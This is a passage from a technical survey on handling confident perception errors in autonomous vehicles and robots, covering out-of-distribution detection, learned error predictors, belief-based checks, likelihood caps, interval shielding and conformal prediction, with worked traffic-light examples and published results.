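Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that unusual features are a poor sign even that an image comes from a different source from the training data, because a classifier learns only what helps it separate its own classes. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.537 at separating dogs from familiar images, where 0.5 is chance.

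Detectors based on the classifier's output also did badly. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, these thresholds also accepted over 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

A corrupted picture of a familiar object raises a different problem, because the model may still classify it correctly. Shin and Kim tested whether several scores could separate correct classifications from wrong ones on ImageNet-C. The table shows their results for noise, with 0.5 again meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect separation.

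| Score | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.858 | 0.844 | 0.852 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.492 | 0.724 | 0.652 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.371 | 0.785 | 0.740 |
| Shin and Kim's combined score | 0.858 | 0.851 | 0.852 |

On ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis distance was worse than chance at detecting wrong readings, because they usually had more normal features than the correct ones. Filtering on it would generally have raised the error rate. On the other two networks it was useful, but less than softmax confidence was. A designer therefore has to test a detector again after changing the network.

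*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* cites several recent studies in which methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs generally did worse at finding wrong predictions. On clean images, Gogulapati's simple feature distance also did worse than entropy. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) treats detecting unfamiliar inputs and finding wrong predictions as complementary tasks and combines methods for both in one classifier.

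Shin and Kim's results come from images with the same type and severity of corruption. A detector that could only tell noisy images from clean ones would score about 0.5 on this test, but it could still help a system that receives both. Whether it helps depends on how useful the noisy images are to the system. In the previous section's illustration, rejecting all of them helped at the junction but did harm on the flower grid.

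Li and colleagues point out that many users would rather have a model that handles noisy images than one that only flags them. The two aims can conflict. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain about a large set of unrelated photographs, it became better at flagging most kinds of unfamiliar object, but its accuracy on altered images of familiar objects fell by over 10%.

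The combined score in the table barely improved on softmax confidence under noise, except on Swin-B. Shin and Kim compute it by converting softmax confidence and feature typicality into percentiles, then taking a weighted average of their logarithms. The score depends heavily on confidence, which has 95% of the weight on ViT-B/16. An image with the highest possible confidence but features less typical than those of 99.9% of correctly read images would still rank above an image with average features and confidence at the 70th percentile. To stop confident errors, a check must be able to reject an image however confident the model is.

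Removing softmax confidence from the score would still leave some errors undetected. Shin and Kim note that their method can't detect a corrupted image whose features are typical of the wrong class. If snow gives a red light the features of an ordinary green one, the image's distance to the green class will be small.

### Learning from a second source

A separate network can learn to predict the perception model's errors directly, but it needs many examples of those errors. Rabiee and Biswas collected them without human labelling, in a method they call introspective perception. While a robot operates, a more accurate source measures the same quantity as the perception model, and the robot records the difference as the model's error on that image. The separate network learns to predict this error from the image alone.

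The more accurate source is needed only for training. A company could put expensive sensors on a few robots and use the resulting error predictor on the whole fleet. In one test, the perception model estimated distances from a pair of cameras, and a Kinect depth sensor provided the reference. The error predictor learned, for example, that reflections in puddles could make the model detect obstacles that weren't there. Rabiee and Biswas grouped the predicted errors and found two main sources: reflections and glare, and dark stripes at the bottom of walls.

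Later images can also provide the reference. Rabiee and Biswas used this method with software that tracks a camera's position by matching points between images. After a robot has seen a point from several positions, it can calculate where the point should have appeared in an earlier image and how far off the match was. Similarly, a car could use a clear close-up of a traffic light to label the images it took from farther away, if the light did not change in between.

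The tracking software then gave less weight to points where the predictor expected large errors. The test data came from a campus where the robot had driven more than 7 km in total. The average distance between tracking failures rose from 357 to 621 metres, and the error in the measured movement fell from 9.2% to 5.9%. On KITTI, a standard set of driving recordings with few difficult scenes, the error was 0.77% with or without the predictor.

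Rabiee and Biswas compared the error predictor with an ensemble of three networks, and the results were mixed. They tested both on a neural network that estimates distance in simulated scenes. The ensemble scored 0.72 on F1, a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, and the error predictor scored 0.69. In an unfamiliar environment, the scores were 0.72 and 0.65. The predictor's error probabilities fitted the data better in both environments, and it needed less computation. Rabiee and Biswas did not separately report how many confident errors each method caught.

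An error predictor can learn that glare causes mistakes even when the perception model is confident. But it uses the same image as the perception model, so it can also miss faults that were absent from its training data. Engineers must retrain or adjust it whenever they change the perception model. Discarding doubtful points can also leave the software with too few points. In two simulated drives with fast turns, the software lost track more often with the predictor than without it.

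Donley and Moore's planner for deck landings and Rabanser and Papernot's extra network, both described earlier, are later examples of predicting errors directly.

A second sensor can also check readings while the system is running, if it measures the same quantity and doesn't share the camera's fault. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can confirm that there is an obstacle ahead but not that a lamp is green. Heavy fog can impair both lidar and cameras.

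### Agreement with the predicted state

A system that keeps a belief can also compare each reading with what it expected. To measure agreement, it can multiply each state's predicted probability by the perception model's probability for the same state, then add up the results:

agreement = Σₛ f(s | image) × Pr(s | b, a)

The calculations below are illustrations, and the check rejects any reading with an agreement below 0.1.

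This check works well on impossible jumps. In the earlier example, the robot could only be in cell A or cell B, but the perception model was almost certain it was in a distant cell C. The agreement is at most one in a million, so the check rejects the reading and the belief keeps its previous odds. More confidence in C would lower the agreement further.

The check is weaker when the error is plausible. At the junction, the prediction is 80% red and 20% green, and the model misreads the red light as green with 98% confidence. The agreement between the prediction and the reading is 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 0.21. The reading passes the check and raises the belief in green from 20% to 92.5%.

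Raising the limit to 0.25 would reject this error, but it would also reject an equally confident correct reading of a green light. Suppose the model outputs green with 98% confidence for every green light and for 10% of red ones. In 100 images, 20 showing green lights and 80 showing red, it would output green 28 times and be correct 20 times. The stricter check would therefore discard 20 correct readings to remove 8 errors.

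The check can also keep a false belief in place. After the car accepts the error, its belief that the light is green is 92.5%. Suppose it treats the colour as fixed, and the model correctly assigns 98% to red on the next image. The agreement is 0.925 × 0.02 + 0.075 × 0.98, or 0.09, so the check rejects the correction. It will reject every later image like this one, because rejected images don't change the belief.

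If the system allows for the light changing, its belief in green falls to 57% before the next image, as in the earlier example. The agreement with a 98% red reading is then 0.43, which is high enough for the system to accept the correction.

For measurements such as position, engineers often use a chi-squared test, which divides the squared difference between two estimates by the expected variance of that difference. Suppose the system predicts that an obstacle is 10 metres away and the sensor reports 12, each with an independent error whose standard deviation is 0.5 metres. The expected variance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the test gives 4 / 0.5 = 8. This exceeds 3.84, the limit that rejects 5% of valid readings. Rabiee and Biswas used a 5% test of this kind to check that camera and lidar estimates of the robot's movement agreed before they trained the error predictor.

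The test's result depends on the stated uncertainties. If the system underestimates the error in its prediction, the expected variance is too small and the test rejects too many correct readings.

A system could treat several rejections in a row as a sign that its belief is wrong. But dirt on the lens can also cause repeated rejections, so the system may need a different viewpoint or sensor to tell whether the problem is its belief or the lens.

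### Agreement with the rules of the task

Some readings are suspicious because they break a rule about the world. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) uses such rules to track an agent's progress through a task. A vision-language model answers yes-or-no questions about each image, such as whether the agent is on a red object. The system combines these answers with a belief about the agent's current stage in the task. It uses error rates measured on labelled recordings instead of the model's confidence in each answer, so a confident false answer has no more effect than an uncertain one.

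In the paper's worked example, an agent on an 8 × 8 grid must reach a red object. The grid has six objects, a circle and a triangle in each of red, green and blue. Every object has a colour and a shape, so "red" can't be true unless "circle" or "triangle" is also true. Before the image arrives, the agent has a probability of 58/64 of being on an empty cell and 1/64 of being on each object. The model detects each colour or shape 90% of the time when it is present and reports it 5% of the time when it is absent.

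Suppose the model reports only "red". There are two main explanations:

- The cell is empty and "red" is false: 58/64 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.037
- The agent is on a red object and the model missed its shape: 2/64 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.002

After normalisation, the reading raises the probability that the agent has reached a red object from 3% to only 6%. A system that took the label as true would have declared the task complete.

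If the model reports "red" and "circle" together, the totals become about 0.002 for not having reached a red object and 0.011 for having reached one, which raises the belief that the task is complete to 84%. The calculation uses only the labels, so an incorrect pair has the same effect as a correct one.

The 84% also assumes that errors in colour and shape are independent, in which case the model would report a red circle in only about 0.2% of images of empty cells. If a fault made it do so in 2% of those images, the correct belief after seeing the report would be about 35%, but a system that assumed independence would still calculate 84%.

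Rules can also cover the order of events. A drawer has to be unlocked before it can open, so a false "open" reading for a locked drawer does not advance the task. Parac and Ardon tested this with a simulated robot arm that learned from recorded movements. The table shows how often the arm completed each task with four ways of tracking progress.

| Task | Labels taken as true | Belief without rules | Belief with rules | Perfect labels |
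|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 59% | 49% | 98% | 98% |
| Close and lock both | 16% | 13% | 53% | 97% |
| Put cube in drawer | 84% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 53% | 44% | 73% | 72% |

The rules helped most where the labels were poor. The labels for whether the window was fully open were right only 58% of the time, but the lock labels were right at least 98% of the time, which probably helped to compensate. The rules were not enough for closing and locking, the only task that required the system to detect a closed drawer and window. A different learning method reached 92% on that task with the same labels, so tracking was not the only cause of the failures.

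Parac and Ardon also added errors to the labels on the grid. In one task, the agent had to visit all six objects in a set order of colours. With 5% of labels reversed at random, it succeeded 16% of the time when it took the labels as true and 52% when it used the rules. These errors were independent, which suits the method because independent errors are more likely than shared ones to break a rule. When the system assumed an error rate twice the real 5%, success fell to zero because the belief became too vague to learn from.

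A rule that is too strict can rule out a real but unexpected change, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Parac and Ardon therefore give a small positive probability to any change that would move the task to a new stage. They also tested whether a language model could write the prior probabilities that encode these rules. Its priors matched the experts' in 119 of 120 runs, but the arm and grid experiments above used the experts' priors.

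Similar rules could help at the junction. If cars are crossing from the side, the traffic light facing the vehicle is probably not green, and a sideways-facing camera could detect those cars even with snow on the lamp. When there are no other cars, this rule gives no evidence about the colour of the light.

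## Limiting how much one image can change the belief

All the checks in the previous section let some errors through. A designer can instead assume that some accepted readings will be wrong and limit how far any one reading can move the belief or change the action. The limit also applies to correct readings, so the system learns more slowly from good images.

### Measured error rates

One way to limit how much one image can change the belief is to replace the model's confidence score with its measured error rates, as in the methods of Simpson and colleagues and of Parac and Ardon.

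The traffic-light model in the earlier illustration is right 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, so a green answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.33 and raises a 20% belief in green to only 25%. If the system instead trusted an output of 98% green, 1% red and 1% yellow, the ratio would be 98 and the belief would rise to 96%.

The measured rates are averages over the test images, so they depend on how many of those images were corrupted. Suppose 90% of the images are clear and read with 98% accuracy, while the other 10% are noisy and read with 40% accuracy. Overall accuracy is then 92.2%, and a green answer has a likelihood ratio of about 24, when it should be 98 for clear images and only 1.33 for noisy ones. A noisy image misread as green would still raise the belief in green from 20% to 86%. Separate rates for clear and noisy images would solve this, but the system would then need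 another way to tell which kind of image it has.

The designer can also keep some of the information in the model's confidence by treating "green, above 95%" and "green, below 95%" as separate answers and measuring how often the model gives each one for green and red lights. If the model gives the first answer for half of green lights and a fifth of red ones, that answer has a likelihood ratio of 2.5, even when the stated confidence is 98%.

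### A fixed cap

A simpler method needs no table of error rates. Before every update, the system mixes the model's output with a constant share c of the uniform distribution:

(1 − c) × f(colour | image) + c/n

Here n is the number of classes. This amounts to assuming that every output has a probability c of being meaningless. The weighted filter also mixes in the uniform distribution, but its share shrinks to almost nothing when the model is confident. With a constant share, the likelihood ratio between two classes can never exceed

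1 + n(1 − c)/c

With three colours and a share of 30%, the cap is 8, so even an output of 100% green can raise a belief of 20% green only to 67%. With the earlier penalties of 100 for running a red light and 15 for waiting, the car would wait. Any share above about 12.2% prevents a single image from making the car cross when its belief is 80% red.

The cap also limits the effect of very small outputs. In the earlier example, a robot that could only be in cell A or B received outputs of one in a million for A and one in a billion for B, which multiplied the odds of A by 1,000. After mixing, both outputs are almost equal to c/n, so the odds barely change.

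The cap makes the system respond more slowly to good images. Suppose the car is 99% sure that the light is red, but the light is green and the system treats its colour as fixed. If every image gives green 98%, the car crosses after two images without the cap and after four with it. A cap on each image also doesn't limit the combined effect of several. Two images at the cap multiply the odds by 64, enough to raise a belief of 20% green to 94%, so a dirty lens can still make the car cross. The same share gives a looser cap when there are more classes. With 25 flowers, a share of 30% allows a ratio of 59.

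### Giving less weight to surprising readings

For quantities such as position, a system can reduce a reading's influence when it is far from the prediction. Nagami and Schwager (2024), in *State Estimation and Belief Space Planning Under Epistemic Uncertainty*, applied this idea to a racing drone. Their system uses a Kalman filter, a standard method that moves the position estimate part of the way from the prediction to the new reading. For one quantity, the fraction is

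K = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance of the prediction and R is the assumed variance of the reading's error. In many systems, the perception network estimates R itself, so a confident misreading gets a small R and a large influence.

Nagami and Schwager calculate R without using an uncertainty estimate from the perception network. They trained a second network to generate the image the camera should capture from a given position. The filter samples several positions from its prediction, generates an image for each, and runs the perception network on those images. R is half the average squared distance between the resulting readings and the predicted position, plus half the squared distance between the reading from the real camera image and the predicted position.

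The second part of R limits how far a reading can move the estimate when it is far from the prediction. Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the perception model reads every generated image perfectly. The sampled positions have a variance of 1, so the first part of R is 0.5. A reading 1 metre from the prediction then moves the estimate by 0.50 metres, while a reading 10 metres away moves it by only 0.19. With R fixed at 0.5, the same readings would move it by 0.67 and 6.7 metres. Under Nagami and Schwager's rule, no single reading in this example can move the estimate by more than 0.58 metres. But if the prediction is wrong by 10 metres, correct readings will at first move the estimate just as little.

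They tested the filter in simulation, with training images either missing or noisy on one side of a racing gate. Over 1,000 runs from uncertain starting estimates on that side, its estimates stayed closer to the drone's true path than those of a filter that used the perception network's own uncertainty. On a track of 12 gates flown three times, the drone hit fewer gates with the filter than with the comparison system, but that system also had a simpler planner, which may explain part of the difference.

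The generator also lets a planner estimate how badly the perception model will do in places the drone has not reached, and choose a route with better views. Planning this way was slow, taking about 56 minutes for one trajectory. The planner also can't anticipate a new fault, because a generator trained on clear images won't produce snowy ones. In snow, only the distance between the real reading and the prediction would raise R.

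### A set of beliefs instead of one

Measured error rates are uncertain because they come from a limited number of images. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, William Scarbro and Ravi Mangal carry this uncertainty through to the choice of action in three steps.

The first step is to put a confidence interval around the rate at which the perception model gives each answer in each true state. The intervals come from the Clopper–Pearson method, as the certified thresholds described earlier do, but here they have both a lower and an upper limit. Suppose a model answers "green" for 95 of 100 green lights and 3 of 100 red ones. The 95% intervals are 88.7% to 98.4% for green lights and 0.6% to 8.5% for red ones. The observed rates give a green answer a likelihood ratio of 32, but with these intervals it could be anywhere from about 10 to 158.

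As with the certified thresholds, 95% confidence that all the intervals are correct at once requires each one to have a much smaller chance of error. With 16 states and 16 possible answers, that chance is about 0.0002, so the intervals have to be wider.

Second, the system keeps every belief consistent with the history and some choice of rates within the intervals. In the traffic-light example, a belief of 20% green becomes a range from 72% to 97.5% after one green answer. The exact set of beliefs becomes too complicated to compute after a few steps, so Scarbro and Mangal enclose it in a simpler shape that records only the lowest and highest probability of each state. They calculate these limits with linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints.

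Their worked example has two states and starts with a belief of 40% to 60% in state 1. The model gives the observed answer with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest new belief in state 1 combines the lowest starting belief with the least favourable rates:

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.538

The highest combines the opposite extremes and gives 0.871.

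Third, a shield checks each action the controller proposes. The designer first lists which actions are safe in each true state. For each belief in the set, the shield adds up the probabilities of the states in which the proposed action is safe. It allows the action only if the lowest of these totals is at least a threshold β. In the worked example, an action that is safe only in state 1 has a lowest total of 0.538, so the shield allows it at β = 0.5 and blocks it at β = 0.6. At the junction, a shield with a β of 85% would stop the car from crossing, because the probability of green could be as low as 72%. With a single belief based on the observed rates, that probability would be 89%, and the shield would let the car cross.

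When the shield blocks an action, the system takes a random action from those the shield allows. If the shield allows none, the system has no action it can take.

### What the shield achieved

Scarbro and Mangal tested the shield on four simulated tasks:

- TaxiNet keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a runway as it taxis. It has 16 states and 16 possible readings, with error rates from a real vision network.
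- Obstacle moves an agent around a grid with obstacles. It has 50 states but only three readings.
- CartPole balances a pole on a moving cart. It has 82 states and 82 readings.
- Refuel moves a vehicle that can run out of fuel. It has 344 states and 29 readings, none of which directly reveals an imminent crash or an empty tank.

The experiment included five shields. The memoryless shield uses only the latest reading. The possible-states shield, from earlier work by Carr and colleagues, tracks which states are possible but ignores how probable each one is. The single-belief shield does an ordinary belief update with the observed error rates. The belief-set shield is the full method. The sampled shield approximates it with 500 beliefs, but has no guarantee because sampling can miss the worst belief.

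The table shows the percentage of runs that failed and the percentage that got stuck, with each shield at the threshold that gave the fewest failures. The rest finished safely. In each of the 200 runs, the simulator drew the true error rates at random from the intervals.

| Shield | TaxiNet: failed / stuck | Obstacle: failed / stuck | CartPole: failed / stuck | Refuel: failed / stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
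| Belief set | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | Too slow | Too slow |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Memoryless | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
| Possible states | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | Too large |

On TaxiNet and Obstacle, using a belief set instead of a single belief reduced failures by about 10 percentage points, but more runs got stuck. The memoryless and possible-states shields failed less often only because they stopped nearly every run. On CartPole, one reading almost identifies the state, so all the shields that could run did equally well.

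When Scarbro and Mangal chose thresholds to maximise safe runs instead, the single belief did better than the belief set, with 63% of runs safe against 53% on TaxiNet and 42% against 31% on Obstacle. On Refuel, the memoryless shield finished 97% of runs safely. The belief set's advantage in failures is also uncertain. In a further TaxiNet test, they varied the width of the intervals and searched within them for the error rates that caused the most failures. At the best settings, the belief set failed in 27% of runs and got stuck in 19.5%, while the single belief failed in 29.5% and got stuck in 0.5%.

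The belief set is also slow to compute. On TaxiNet, each decision took 83 milliseconds on average, compared with 21 for the sampled version and 0.009 for a single belief. A model of a car with many possible positions and several other road users would have far more states than TaxiNet's 344.

### When the intervals miss the true error rates

Scarbro and Mangal prove a lower limit on safety. Suppose an action that is safe in the true state keeps the system in a set of safe states with probability at least γ. If the system starts in that set and the true error rates lie within the intervals, it stays there for H steps with probability at least

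(βγ)^H

In all four tasks, γ is 1. With β = 0.95, the limit for the 20 steps of TaxiNet is 36%, while 66% of the test runs avoided failure. With β = 0.85, the limit is 4%.

The bigger problem is that the condition on the error rates can fail. In the earlier snow example, the model classified 60% of red lights as green, far above the interval of 0.6% to 8.5% from clear images. A green classification should then raise the belief in green from 20% to only 28%. But the set of beliefs runs from 72% to 97.5%, so every belief in it is too high. Adding clear images would narrow the interval and make it even less likely to include the rate in snow. With 30 errors on 1,000 red lights, the interval would run from about 2% to 4%.

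The experiments don't test error rates outside the intervals, because even the search for the most harmful rates stayed within them. Scarbro and Mangal aim to guard against changed error rates only as far as feasible.

A persistent fault can also violate the condition. The proof allows the error rates to vary from step to step, but only within the intervals. If a dirty lens has just made the model misread a red light, the model will probably misread the next image too, so the chance of that error is far above 8.5%. Two green answers in a row would raise even the lowest belief in green to 96%.

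A designer could widen the intervals to include error rates measured in snow, fog and darkness. The shield would then block crossing more often in clear weather too, unless the system could tell which conditions applied.

Another option is to test whether the intervals fit a new environment before using them there. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) learn intervals in one environment and calculate a limit on the risk of failure for any system whose rates lie within them. They then collect data in the new environment and estimate the probability that its rates also lie within the intervals. If the model misread 12 of 20 red lights in snow, for example, the probability that its true error rate is below 8.5% would be practically zero. In tests on a simple simulated task and a car that must climb out of a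 valley, the method reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones. But it needs data with known true states from the new environment before the system operates there.

In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) also use intervals to assess a system before deployment. They group similar states into bins and measure how often the perception model detects an object in each. Because the detection rate can vary within a bin, they widen the confidence interval around it. For example, if the model detects 80% of obstacles between 20 and 30 metres away but only 70% of those at 30 metres, an interval around 80% could be too optimistic for the farthest ones. A program then calculates the highest risk consistent with the widened intervals. They applied the method to automatic braking, including a version with the object detector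 YOLO11 in the CARLA driving simulator. The risk estimate can keep an unsafe system off the road, but it doesn't correct perception errors while the car is driving.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction limits the effect of an error by replacing the model's single answer with a set of answers. For each labelled calibration image, the designer computes a score, such as one minus the probability the model gave to the true class. The designer then finds the threshold that about 90% of these scores fall at or below. For a new image, the set contains every class whose score is at or below that threshold. If the new images come from the same population as the calibration images, at least 90% of the sets will contain the true class on average.

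Suppose the limit is 0.9, so a colour needs a probability of at least 10% to enter the set. An output of 98% green then gives a set containing only green. If the light is red, the set leaves out the true colour, just as Azran and Keren's belief sets can after a confident error. The 90% guarantee allows such misses, but corruption can make them far more common.

*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) calibrated prediction sets on clean images and tested them on ImageNet-C. With a moderate change in brightness, 84% of the sets contained the true class. At the strongest contrast setting, only 5.3% did, and 75.7% of the sets were empty. When a set is empty, the system can at least tell that it can't use the image. But only about 22% of the non-empty sets contained the true class, so most of the sets a planner could have used were wrong.

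Larger sets can restore some of the lost coverage. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compares standard conformal sets with sets that allow for a chosen amount of change in the data. After calibration on 1,000 clean images, the standard sets fell further below their 90% target as noise, blur and fog became more severe. The adjusted sets contained the true class more often, but their coverage also fell with severity, and allowing for more change made them larger. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026), one method reached its target on ImageNet-C only with very large sets. At the junction, a set containing all three colours is safe but gives the car no information.

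How often conformal sets contain the true colour also depends on how common each colour is, a weakness that the intervals of Scarbro and Mangal avoid. Suppose the sets contain the true colour for 99% of green lights and 50% of red ones. If 90% of the calibration images show green lights, 94% of the sets contain the true colour. At a junction where 80% of the lights are red, only 60% would, even if every image were clear. Error rates measured separately for each colour would not change with the mix of lights.

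*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses conformal sets to restrict a system's actions. Scarbro and Mangal compared this shield with theirs on a version of TaxiNet with simulated images. At its strictest setting, the conformal shield had the fewest failures, at 12.5% of runs, but got stuck in 85.5%. The belief set failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. At the conformal shield's most permissive setting, no runs got stuck but 75% failed. One likely reason is that the conformal shield uses only the latest set and treats every state in it alike. Conditions didn't change in this comparison, so it doesn't show which method would handle corrupted images better.

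### Safety margins in vision-based control

A robot that steers by camera can plan to stay farther from obstacles than necessary, so that a misread position doesn't cause a collision. Engineers call this constraint tightening, and *VIGOR-MPC* (2026) describes recent controllers that use it to handle uncertain perception.

Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemically Aware Predictive Visuomotor Control*, set the safety margin around obstacles using a learned limit on the perception error. The limit depends on where the robot is, because some positions are harder to read from an image than others. The controller calculates how far the largest error within the limit could push the robot off its planned path, and keeps the plan at least that far from every obstacle. For example, if an error of 0.1 metres could move the robot by up to 0.3 metres, the plan leaves a margin of 0.3 metres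 plus an allowance for disturbances such as wind. An error within the limit then can't cause a collision, however confident the perception model was.

In a simulated car park, a black rectangle hid part of the overhead camera's view. The learned error limit was larger there, and the car took a path through areas the camera could see better. The training images contained the same rectangle, so this was not a new fault. On 500 images held back from training, 98.8% of the errors were within the limit. If errors were independent, a car taking 30 readings would have about a 30% chance of at least one error outside the limit. Such an error might not cause a crash, but the safety proof would no longer apply.

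*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach and tested it on a real wheeled robot steering by its onboard camera. The controller kept the robot safe more often than the comparison methods did and needed less computing time. The guarantee still assumes that every perception error stays within a limit estimated from data. A larger limit would cover more faults but leave the robot less room to move. Leeman and colleagues had already found that their earlier controller could become too cautious when the camera gave no information about whole regions.
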